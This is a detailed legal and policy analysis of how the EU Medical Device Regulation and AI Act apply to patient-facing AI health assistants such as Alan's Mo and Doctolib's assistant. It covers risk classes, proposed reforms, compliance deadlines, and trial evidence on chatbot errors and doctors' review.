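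## The product-safety view: the assistant is a medical device

A product safety specialist would ask whether the software meets the EU definition of a medical device, rather than who may practise medicine. If it does, an outside body usually has to check the evidence that it is safe and effective before patients use it.

### The test for software

Under Article 2(1) of the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of experts from the national authorities, explains how to apply this definition to apps and AI in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11. *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025) found that the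 current revision, from June 2025, clarifies several points but changes nothing of substance. The guidance is not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Software means a set of instructions that turns input data into output data, so both assistants qualify, whether they run on a patient's phone or in the cloud.

The guidance then excludes programs that only store, transmit or search for information. Operators can use their comparison with a search tool that finds a page and puts it into plain words to argue for this exclusion. It covers "simple search", such as looking up a record in a library, but not a natural-language search that contributes to a medical purpose. Mo also does more than search when it asks whether the calf is warm and bases its advice on the reply.

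The software must also act for the benefit of an individual patient. Medical atlases, scientific literature and generic treatment pathways don't meet this condition because they aren't directed at anyone in particular. An answer that depends on the state of one woman's calf meets it, as does the "personalized guidance" described in Alan's terms.

That leaves the medical purpose, which causes most of the disagreement. Under the guidance, a system is a device if its maker intends it to suggest or exclude medical conditions. Decision support software is also a device if it combines general medical knowledge with one patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment to professionals "and/or users". An assistant that links a swollen calf to a possible clot fits both descriptions well. "See a doctor today" on its own is a less clear case, because it names no disease. But the software can choose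 "today" over "next week" only by estimating what might be wrong, so a regulator would probably treat the advice as part of diagnosis.

The danger of a wrong answer doesn't affect whether an assistant meets the definition of a medical device, so an operator can't escape the definition by proving that its assistant is reliable. Risk matters later, in deciding the device's class.

The leading judgment on software, *Snitem* (C-329/16), arose from a French case. French law required software that helps doctors prescribe to have a national certificate. Snitem, the French device industry's association, and Philips France challenged that requirement before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The Court had to decide whether such software is a medical device (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, 2017). Fieldfisher's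 *Update on e-health* lists the functions at issue, which were using a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that one such function is enough to make software a medical device, and that the software need not act on the body, as Mondaq's *Classification Of Software As A Medical Device* explains.

The guidance expressly includes software for laypeople and gives the example of a program that recommends insulin doses to patients. It therefore gives little support to an operator who argues that *Snitem*, which concerned software for doctors, applies only to such software. If Mo read a member's reimbursement history, found that she takes a blood thinner and warned her against taking ibuprofen, it would be doing almost exactly what the Court described.

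### What a disclaimer is worth

Article 2(12) of the MDR defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and sales material, and in the clinical evaluation. A "this is not medical advice" disclaimer in the terms of use is therefore only one piece of evidence. An advertisement that invites people to ask about their symptoms is also evidence, and it may indicate a medical purpose.

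The Court of Justice returned to the subject on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case about plastic wristbands that hospitals print with a patient's details. The manufacturer, Zebra Technologies, had promoted them with statistics on medical errors and a reminder to give the right drug to the right patient. A German association that polices unfair competition argued that the blank wristbands were medical devices. The Court disagreed because the wristbands met neither of its two requirements for a medical device. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), a product must have both a medical purpose in what the manufacturer says about its use and an objective ability to serve such a purpose.

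Under this ruling, general claims that an assistant improves access to care or reduces errors will not make it a device, because they don't describe a medical use. But operators will find it harder to rely on careful wording, because courts have to read the manufacturer's statements as their recipient would. A patient who reads that Mo offers information on symptoms, suggestions for self-care and guidance tailored to her will probably expect it to help her work out what is wrong.

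Osborne Clarke adds that a manufacturer cannot take a device outside the MDR by removing the medical language. That is probably right, but the Court didn't have to decide it, because the wristbands had no medical function. Operators have a better argument in an older judgment, *Brain Products* (C-219/11), from 2012. A company sold equipment that records electrical activity in the brain and said it was not a medical device. The Court held that a product is not a medical device if its manufacturer did not intend it for medical use, even if it examines the human body.

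Alan and Doctolib would have difficulty comparing their assistants to the brain recorder, because researchers had a non-medical use for it, and it is hard to think of a non-medical reason for asking a patient whether her calf is swollen. If the disclaimer excludes the product's main use, a court is likely to give more weight to the design.

Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* recommends checking software feature by feature. Transcribing a consultation or filling in a record can remain administrative. Software is more likely to be a device if it identifies a condition, calculates a risk, ranks possible diagnoses or recommends treatment. An operator that wants to rely on its disclaimer should therefore build the assistant to match it. When a member describes a symptom, the assistant would have to give general information or refer her to a professional, without asking the questions that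 distinguish one disease from another. This would make the assistant less useful, but the operator could defend calling its output information.

### Rule 11 and the patient's own decisions

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, puts software in one of four risk classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

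The Medical Device Coordination Group applies the rule's higher classes only if decisions based on wrong information are "reasonably likely" to cause the harms specified for those classes. Without this limit, the rule could put almost every symptom checker in class III, because wrong advice about a headache or a sore calf occasionally kills someone. The Group also offers an indicative table, based on work by the IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators. The table combines how serious the patient's situation is with how much the software's output contributes to their care.

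| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software guides the next step in care | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

For example, software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is in class III, and software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in class IIb.

Rule 11 doesn't specify whose decisions count. A manufacturer could argue that only professionals take decisions "with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes", and that a patient who chooses to rest her leg is just looking after herself. Her assistant would then be "other software" in class I, and no notified body would check it. The guidance's version of the table gives this reading some support because it refers to "clinical management".

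The case for including patients' decisions is stronger. The rule's wording does not limit it to professionals, and the Coordination Group considers that its first part generally applies to all medical device software. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) reports that, in practice, most apps for patients who manage their own condition have ended up in class IIa. The guidance does assign class I to an app that predicts ovulation to help women conceive, but the app's users are not deciding about a disease or its treatment.

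The narrow reading would also have a perverse result, because software would get the lightest checks when no doctor is there to notice its mistakes. The IMDRF's 2014 framework instead treats a serious situation as critical when laypeople use the software without support from specialised professionals. By that logic, Alan's move from reviewing every message to reviewing mainly flagged ones could have raised Mo's class, even if its answers had stayed the same.

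### Four replies to one patient

Suppose a woman writes that she has had a throbbing headache on one side since this morning, and asks about a prescription her doctor gave her last week. The table lists four possible replies and shows how the test would apply to software that its manufacturer designed to give each one.

| Reply | What the software does | Medical device? | Class under the current Rule 11 |
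|---|---|---|---|
| "*Per os* on your prescription means by mouth." | Explains a term in the same way for everyone. | No | None |
| "Migraine often causes throbbing pain on one side of the head." | Gives general facts about a disease. | No, if she would get the same facts whatever her symptoms. | None |
| "See a doctor today." | Judges from her symptoms how urgently she needs care. | Probably | IIa, or IIb if it has to recognise emergencies |
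| "This is probably a migraine. Take ibuprofen." | Names a likely disease and recommends a medicine. | Yes | At least IIa, possibly IIb or III |

The second reply can be general information in one conversation and a suggested diagnosis in another, depending on why the software chose it. If the patient had asked what migraine is, the reply would be like an encyclopaedia entry. If she has described a one-sided headache and the assistant responds with facts about migraine, she will reasonably take this as a suggestion that she has one.

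The class of the last two depends on which patients the manufacturer intends them for. A tool for adults already diagnosed with migraine, with a reliable check for warning signs, could plausibly remain in class IIa. A tool that accepts any headache has to distinguish migraine from meningitis or bleeding in the brain. Sending a patient with warning signs to a doctor guides the next step in a critical situation, which is class IIb in the table. Telling the same patient that it is a migraine amounts to a diagnosis in that situation, which points to class III.

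Device law classifies products, not individual messages. If an assistant designed not to give diagnoses gives one anyway, that would normally be a fault and would not change the product's intended purpose. But if the operator intends a single assistant to give all four replies, the strictest applicable part of Rule 11 determines the class of the whole product.

The guidance lets manufacturers split a product into modules and certify only the medical ones. Doctolib could easily separate its appointment calendar from its assistant. Splitting the assistant would be harder, because a patient can ask what a word means and then ask about her symptoms in the same message, and the same language model may answer both questions. The manufacturer would have to show users clearly which parts are medical and demonstrate that all the parts are safe together.

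### What each class requires

Every class requires a quality management system, technical documentation and a clinical evaluation. The clinical evaluation is the manufacturer's assessment of data showing that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The data can come from the manufacturer's own studies, published research or equivalent devices. The classes differ mainly in who checks this work and how often the manufacturer must report on safety.

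| Class | Check before sale | Clinical evidence | Routine safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The manufacturer declares conformity itself. | Clinical evaluation | Updated when necessary |
| IIa | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the documentation for a sample of the devices. | Clinical evaluation | At least every two years |
| IIb | As for IIa, but normally with a larger sample. | Clinical evaluation | At least every year |
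| III | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the documentation for every device. | Clinical evaluation, normally including a clinical investigation on people | At least every year |

Sampling does not reduce the review for a company with one assistant, because that assistant is the only product to sample. In practice, the important difference is between class I, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant, and classes IIa, IIb and III, where a notified body must be involved. Assistants in those three classes are also generally subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

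Alan's 2024 trial would be a start on a clinical evaluation but probably not enough, because a notified body would want evidence for the version patients use now. Alan and Doctolib also cannot use the MDR's long transition for older software. The transition covers certain products that were in class I under the previous rules and need a notified body under the MDR, but only if the manufacturer declared their conformity before 26 May 2021.

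After launch, the manufacturer of a device in any class must report serious incidents to the ANSM. The deadline is generally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health and two days for a serious threat to public health. An incident counts as serious if it could have led to serious harm, even if it did not. If Mo were a device and told a member with a likely clot to stretch and rest, Alan might have to report that answer even if a reviewer caught it, telephoned in time and the member recovered. Alan now uses its reviewers' findings to improve Mo, but under device law it would also have to report some of them to the ANSM.

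Product changes are a particular problem for assistants built on other companies' models. The Coordination Group requires manufacturers to assess whether a change to a product's function, intended use or essential design affects its status or class. If Alan replaced one of Mo's models with its successor, Mo's advice about a headache could change even if the wording of the terms didn't. Alan would have to test the new version and update its clinical evaluation. From class IIa upwards, it would also have to tell its notified body about substantial changes and, for some of them, wait for approval. Model suppliers withdraw old versions on their own timetables, so an operator that takes months to validate a replacement needs a contract that keeps the old version available.

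The Commission has proposed a partial solution. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that manufacturers could agree a plan for future changes, including changes to AI, with their notified body in advance. This could work well for routine updates within tested limits, but it is less certain that a notified body could approve a switch to a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What the operators declare and who can challenge it

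The purposes Alan and Doctolib describe for their products do not include diagnosis or treatment, as one would expect from companies that think their products are outside the MDR.

Other companies have accepted device status. Infermedica, a Polish company whose software asks patients about their symptoms and advises them how urgently they need care, has obtained class IIb certification. The German company behind Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for doctors that uses a large language model, announced certification in the same class in 2025. These certifications weaken any claim that conversational software can't meet the requirements, but they do not prove that Mo is a device, because the manufacturers chose to claim a medical purpose. Prof. Valmed is also an imperfect comparison because doctors can check its answers against their own knowledge.

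In France, the ANSM can challenge an operator's view that its product is not a medical device. Under Articles 93 to 97 of the MDR, it can demand documents, inspect the manufacturer and assess a product that it suspects of being unsafe or non-compliant. If it concluded that an assistant was an uncertified device, it could order the operator to make it comply and, if the operator did not, restrict or withdraw it. The operator could contest the decision in court. A member state can also ask the Commission to decide whether a product is a device, and that decision applies throughout the EU.

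A competitor or trade association may act sooner than the authority. The German association brought the wristband case under unfair competition law, and *Report Produktrecht*, a German bulletin on product law, also lists a 2023 Hamburg appeal court decision on a dermatology app under unfair competition law. French law also lets a company sue a rival that gains an unfair advantage by ignoring regulations. A company that has paid for clinical studies and audits to certify its symptom checker would have an obvious reason to sue the provider of an uncertified assistant that offers patients much the same service.

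General chatbots are harder to classify as medical devices. A supplier can argue that it made a tool for every subject and that users choose to ask about their health. *Brain Products* supports this argument, but it is weaker if the supplier markets a version for health questions, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health. The argument also doesn't work for an operator that builds a health assistant on a general model. Alan is Mo's manufacturer and designed it to answer health questions, whatever OpenAI or Google intended for their models.

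### The proposed rewrite of Rule 11

Many assistants could avoid assessment by a notified body if the EU changes Rule 11. The European Commission proposed this change on 16 December 2025 as part of a wider revision of device law, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission expects the whole package to save €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025).

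The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes the proposed rule as a fundamental change. Medical software whose output confers a clinical benefit would start in class I, where almost no such software falls today. Baker McKenzie adds that use in a "serious" or "critical" situation would raise the class to IIa, IIb or III, and warns that these words leave too much room for interpretation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the proposal as a modest change that would leave almost all medical software in class IIa or above.

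COCIR, which represents companies that make medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products, calls for a simpler rule in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*. It objects to several unclear terms, including the distinction between software that "informs" care and software that "drives" it. Lawyers' wide disagreement about the rule's starting point gives this complaint some support. COCIR would keep the patient's situation as a criterion, drop the test of clinical benefit and take account of oversight by health professionals.

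That last criterion would matter a great deal to patient-facing assistants, because it would presumably favour software whose output a professional checks. This suits COCIR's members because they sell largely to hospitals. Mo would have had a stronger claim to favourable treatment in 2024 than it has today. Lawmakers would also have to specify whether the professional must check the answer before the patient reads it.

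The rest of the industry broadly supports the reform. MedTech Europe (2026), the device manufacturers' association, welcomes the proposal's approach to structural problems and asks for improvements in specific areas, such as children's devices and the reuse of single-use devices.

Testing bodies are more worried. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association would prefer to reduce checks and costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Some of its members work as notified bodies and would lose business if more software moved into class I. The association's warning still deserves attention for assistants, because patients can't easily tell whether one is safe by using it.

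TÜV-Verband was responding to the position that the member states adopted on 8 December 2026. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that health ministers agreed on a compromise from the Irish presidency. Six months earlier, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) had recorded broad support for simplification, but also caution from several governments about the combined effect of the changes on safety. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027, and must then agree on a final text with the Council.

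The current Rule 11 will therefore still apply when Doctolib launches its assistant in January. If the default class later becomes class I, a tool limited to minor complaints might need only its manufacturer's own declaration. An assistant that accepts any symptom would be harder to place in class I, because some of the patients using it will have a clot, a stroke or meningitis.

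## What the EU AI Act adds, and when

An assistant's device class also largely determines its operator's duties under the EU AI Act. If device law requires a notified body to check the assistant, it will normally also be a high-risk AI system, and its provider will have to meet a second set of requirements. If not, the operator's main duty to patients under the Act is to tell them that they are talking to an AI. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for medical devices.

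### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the MDR, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product must be assessed by an outside body. MDCG 2025-6 (2025) is joint guidance on medical devices from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. Under this guidance, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet both conditions, and most class I devices do not. The AI Act relies on the device's existing class, so high-risk status never moves a device into a higher one.

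The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that consumer products can also qualify as high-risk, so it makes no difference whether patients or doctors use the assistant. Devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house are an exception. A hospital that built an assistant for its own patients might benefit from this exception, but an insurer or a booking platform would struggle to qualify as a health institution.

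The second route is Annex III, which lists uses that make an AI system high-risk even if it is not a device. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide who gets help first. It also mentions "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Does an assistant fall under point 5(d) if it tells a man with chest pain to call 15, the French medical emergency number?

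Alan's chat assistant probably does not fall under the AI Act's high-risk category for emergency calls and dispatch, judging by the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission takes the meaning of "emergency call" from EU telecoms law, where it is a communication, which can be a text message, with a centre that a public authority runs or the state recognises. Alan's chat is not such a centre. The assistant does not send ambulances either, because the user has to call and the dispatch service decides whether to send one.

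The mention of triage is harder to interpret. One passage of the Commission's draft refers to "dispatching" triage systems, which makes little sense, but in another the Commission treats emergency triage systems as high-risk in themselves. Its examples include software that prioritises patients in emergency departments and a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. Appointment scheduling falls outside this category, so Doctolib's calendar is not covered. An assistant that connected the man to the emergency service and passed on its own urgency rating would be much closer to the examples than one that only told him to call.

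An assistant may be high-risk under Annex III even if its operator argues that it is not a medical device because it makes no diagnosis and only directs people to the right level of care. The Commission's examples of high-risk triage are systems that sort people by urgency "without performing clinical assessment". The more an operator describes its assistant as a tool for recognising emergencies, the better it fits Annex III. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but this does not cover judging how urgently someone needs help.

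A doctor's review would not change the result because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, human involvement has no effect under the draft on whether an Annex III system is high-risk. Mo's terms now require Alan to keep Mo's conversations out of its pricing. Alan has another reason to do so, because point 5(c) of Annex III makes AI high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess risks or set prices for individuals in health insurance.

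The Commission was still taking comments on the draft in July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Neither the draft nor the joint guidance binds the courts.

### What providers and deployers must do

For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties. The table shows those that matter most for an assistant that answers patients.

| Provider's duty | What the Act requires | What it could mean for an assistant |
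|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. | The test questions must resemble those of real users, including older people with several illnesses. |
| Logs (Article 12) | The system must record events automatically throughout its life. | An investigator could find out which model answered and whether the filter cleared the reply. |
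| Information (Article 13) | Instructions must explain what the system can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output. | The operator must know which kinds of question the assistant handles badly. |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to supervise the system effectively, to a degree that suits its risks and autonomy. | Reviewers need the time, training and power to stop or correct a reply. |
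| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must test it against measures chosen in advance. | The provider might set a maximum share of suspected clots that the assistant may fail to refer. |

The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell the provider about problems. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is awkward if the operator has promised that it cannot read the messages. An operator that runs its own assistant, as Alan does, is both provider and deployer.

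The patient is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes. MDCG 2025-6 contrasts this with device law, which counts a layperson who uses a device as a user. The instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, so if Alan is both provider and deployer, it writes them for itself. To learn the assistant's limits, a patient would have to rely mainly on device law, which requires manufacturers to give lay users information they can understand.

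Data governance is difficult for an operator that did not train the model. Alan cannot check whether OpenAI's training data represent French patients, but it can choose its own test data. Testing whether Mo recognises rashes less reliably on dark skin, for example, could involve data about ethnic origin, which EU law specially protects. The Act now lets providers use such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

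Human oversight would be the hardest duty for Alan to meet with Mo in its current form. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each reply, so Alan would not have to go back to its 2024 arrangement. But the oversight has to come from people, and an AI filter now chooses most of the replies that Alan's reviewers see. Alan would have to show that the reviewers can still supervise Mo effectively, and would probably need figures on how many dangerous replies the filter misses.

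The joint guidance treats oversight as a way of reducing risk and sets the order in which such measures should be used. The manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protections such as alarms, and only then rely on information about the remaining risks. A clause saying that members use Mo at their own risk would therefore do little to meet the duty.

### Operators that build on another company's model

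Under Article 3(3), Alan is Mo's provider because it developed the system and offers it under its own name, although other companies trained the models. Those companies are providers of general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter.

An operator that has not developed an AI system can still become its provider under Article 25(1). An insurer that licensed a high-risk symptom checker and put its own brand on it would take over the provider's duties, unless the contract left those duties with the original provider. The insurer would also become the provider if it offered members a general office chatbot for emergency triage, because this new purpose would make the chatbot high-risk.

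In such cases the original provider has to help. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator should therefore read the provider's terms before it builds a medical service on a general chatbot.

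A company that supplies only a model or another component has a different duty under Article 25(4). It must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system what information, technical access and other help it will give. The Omnibus added AI models to this provision by name and made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Alan gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so it needs an agreement that also secures information that only OpenAI has.

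These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules. Until then, operators can use Article 53, which already requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the versions of Gemini and Claude on Alan's list.

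### What applies now and what comes later

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In a chat where both doctors and an AI write to patients, it is not obvious which is answering. The duty does not depend on device class or high-risk status. The Commission published guidelines on the duty two weeks before it took effect, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

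Alan labelled Mo's messages in its 2024 trial, so it should be able to meet the basic disclosure duty easily. Corrections that Mo writes for reviewers need more care, because members could mistake them for the reviewer's own words. Article 50 does not require Alan to tell members whether a professional has read a reply, although they may care more about that than about who wrote it.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market in August 2026, such as Mo, had until 2 December to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Operators must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, including that of the professionals who review its answers. Since the Omnibus, companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

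The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new deadlines. Those that matter for assistants are as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model suppliers | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are talking to an AI | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated text by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
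| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. Under the new dates, an emergency triage tool that is not a medical device has to comply eight months before one that is.

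Mo and Doctolib's assistant might remain exempt from the high-risk duties for even longer. Under Article 111(2), these duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The joint guidance of 2025 applied this exemption to each individual product, but the European Parliament and Council have since extended it to every unit of the same type and model.

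Relying heavily on this relief would be risky for operators. The Omnibus's preamble refers to systems "lawfully placed on the market", and an assistant that lacked a required device certificate would be unlikely to qualify. Operators could also lose the relief by replacing an assistant's language model, since that could well count as a significant change, and few will want to run a 2028 model for years.

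### Why devices stayed under both laws

Device manufacturers' associations wanted their members to comply through device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed moving the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, alongside the product's own law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into the product's own law. The final compromise moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

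The case for keeping both laws is that they deal with different risks. The MDR requires evidence that software is safe and performs as intended, but it does not expressly address biased data or unpredictable model behaviour. Manufacturers can reply that a competent clinical evaluation would reveal many of these problems anyway. Both laws also require manufacturers to carry out risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale.

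The Omnibus reduces the duplication but does not end it. Manufacturers can keep one set of technical documentation, and the notified body assesses the AI requirements as part of the device procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit AI Act duties because device law already gives equivalent protection.

The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR would go further and make device law the main framework. According to Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird cited in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), manufacturers would meet the AI requirements through normal device approval, and the EU would probably set the specific obligations in rules under the MDR. He compared this with cars, where the AI requirements also sit in the sector's own law. The change could be harmless for patients if those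 rules kept the duties on data, logs and oversight. But the EU would still have to write them, and if the AI Act's duties ended first, patients would go without those protections in the meantime.

### If assistants move to class I

The same proposal contains the new Rule 11, which could take some assistants out of the high-risk category without any change to the AI Act. If it put Mo in class I, no notified body would be involved, so Mo would fail the second condition of Article 6(1) and would not be high-risk by the first route. Class I devices that measure something still need a notified body, but an assistant that only asks questions doesn't measure anything.

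Alan would then have no duty under the AI Act to test Mo on representative data, keep logs or organise human oversight, though it would still have to tell members that they were talking to an AI. Device law would still require a clinical evaluation, but nobody outside the company would have to check it before launch. A single decision about risk class therefore removes both the outside check and the AI Act duties on testing, logs and oversight.

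Under the European Commission's draft, an emergency triage system that falls outside Article 6(1) would still be high-risk under point 5(d) of Annex III. Its provider would have to meet the duties on data, logs and oversight, but would assess its own compliance. An operator that wanted to avoid these duties would have a reason to have its assistant tell patients to call 15 instead of connecting them, even if a direct connection would be safer for someone with chest pain.

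## Evidence on wrong answers and on doctors' review

Whichever law applies, it matters how often an assistant gives an answer that could harm the patient and how often a reviewing doctor notices. Researchers can measure both. Operators can defend light supervision if dangerous answers are very rare, but otherwise the safety of the service depends largely on its reviewers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models now score higher than most doctors on structured clinical tests, but nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios instead of data from real patients.

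### Alan's trial of Mo

Alan tested Mo on real patients between 30 September and 20 October 2024. Members began 1,566 conversations during Mo's opening hours. Mo excluded 640 because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to 474 of the remaining 926 patients, chosen at random, and the other 452 talked only to a doctor.

Lizée and colleagues report that 340 patients accepted the offer of Mo, 81 declined and 53 did not reply within 15 minutes, after which a doctor took over. Alan publicised an acceptance rate of 81%, which leaves out the patients who did not reply. The rate is 72% when they are included. Of the 340 who accepted, 298 finished their conversation with Mo.

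Alan then asked patients to rate the conversation.

| Average patient rating | With Mo | Doctor only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Empathy (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

Only the differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant, and both were small. Patients rated 20% of the eligible conversations, and the share was lower in the Mo group (17%) than in the control group (24%). Every patient who finished with Mo also heard from a doctor afterwards, so the trial compared Mo followed by a doctor to a doctor alone, and did not test what patients would think of Mo on its own.

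The doctors' ratings are more relevant to safety. They reviewed 1,265 messages from Mo, rated 45 of them (3.6%) poor and hid another three. They found inaccuracies in about 5% of the 298 completed conversations. The inaccuracies in one conversation were potentially dangerous, but the doctors did not judge any conversation dangerous overall. Alan's public statement that "no conversation raised patient safety concerns" is more favourable than the paper's findings.

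The raters were the general practitioners who staffed Alan's chat and supervised these same conversations, and they knew they were rating Mo. Nobody rated the control group's doctors in the same way, so the trial cannot show whether Mo makes more or fewer mistakes than a doctor. Alan randomised the patients, but that only helps to compare their experience. Alan Tech paid for the study, and five of the six authors were employees with stock options. The ratings may still be right, but a regulator would want independent doctors to repeat them without knowing who wrote each answer.

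Alan did not measure health outcomes, which is the largest gap. Lizée and colleagues write that the hidden messages caused no harm, but they describe no follow-up on whether patients recovered, went to hospital or later received a different diagnosis. They acknowledge that the trial was also too small to detect rare dangers. Finding no dangerous conversation among 298 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 100, at the 95% confidence level. The patients offered Mo were 32 on average, and Alan excluded conversations with pictures or documents, which members have since shared with Mo.

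Alan does not appear to have published a comparable trial of the current version.

### Patients using a chatbot without a doctor

A randomised trial led by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether chatbots help the public judge symptoms. Nearly 1,300 people in the UK read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to an emergency department. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). The control group could use any other method, such as an internet search.

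Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using a chatbot named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in about 44%, no better than the control group. The same models had done clearly better when the researchers typed in the scenarios themselves. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the gap: participants often did not know what to tell the chatbot, small changes in their wording produced very different answers, and participants struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

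An assistant that asks whether the calf is warm or swollen may avoid some of this, because the patient doesn't have to guess which facts matter. But she would still have trouble spotting one bad recommendation among several good ones. In a review of the trial, CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, points out that the participants were playing a role, that they came from an online platform and may have been unusually comfortable with digital tools, and that the results cover only three models. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting lesson is that a model's own test score does not predict how well patients will do with it, so a clinical evaluation of a patient-facing assistant needs to include patients.

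Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, to produce 960 responses. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

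It did well on cases of intermediate urgency, where it was most reliable. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers ran the test, adds that the product recognised textbook emergencies. The woman with the painful calf would probably fall in the intermediate group. But if she also became slightly breathless, the clot might have reached her lung, and she would need an assistant that recognises less obvious emergencies.

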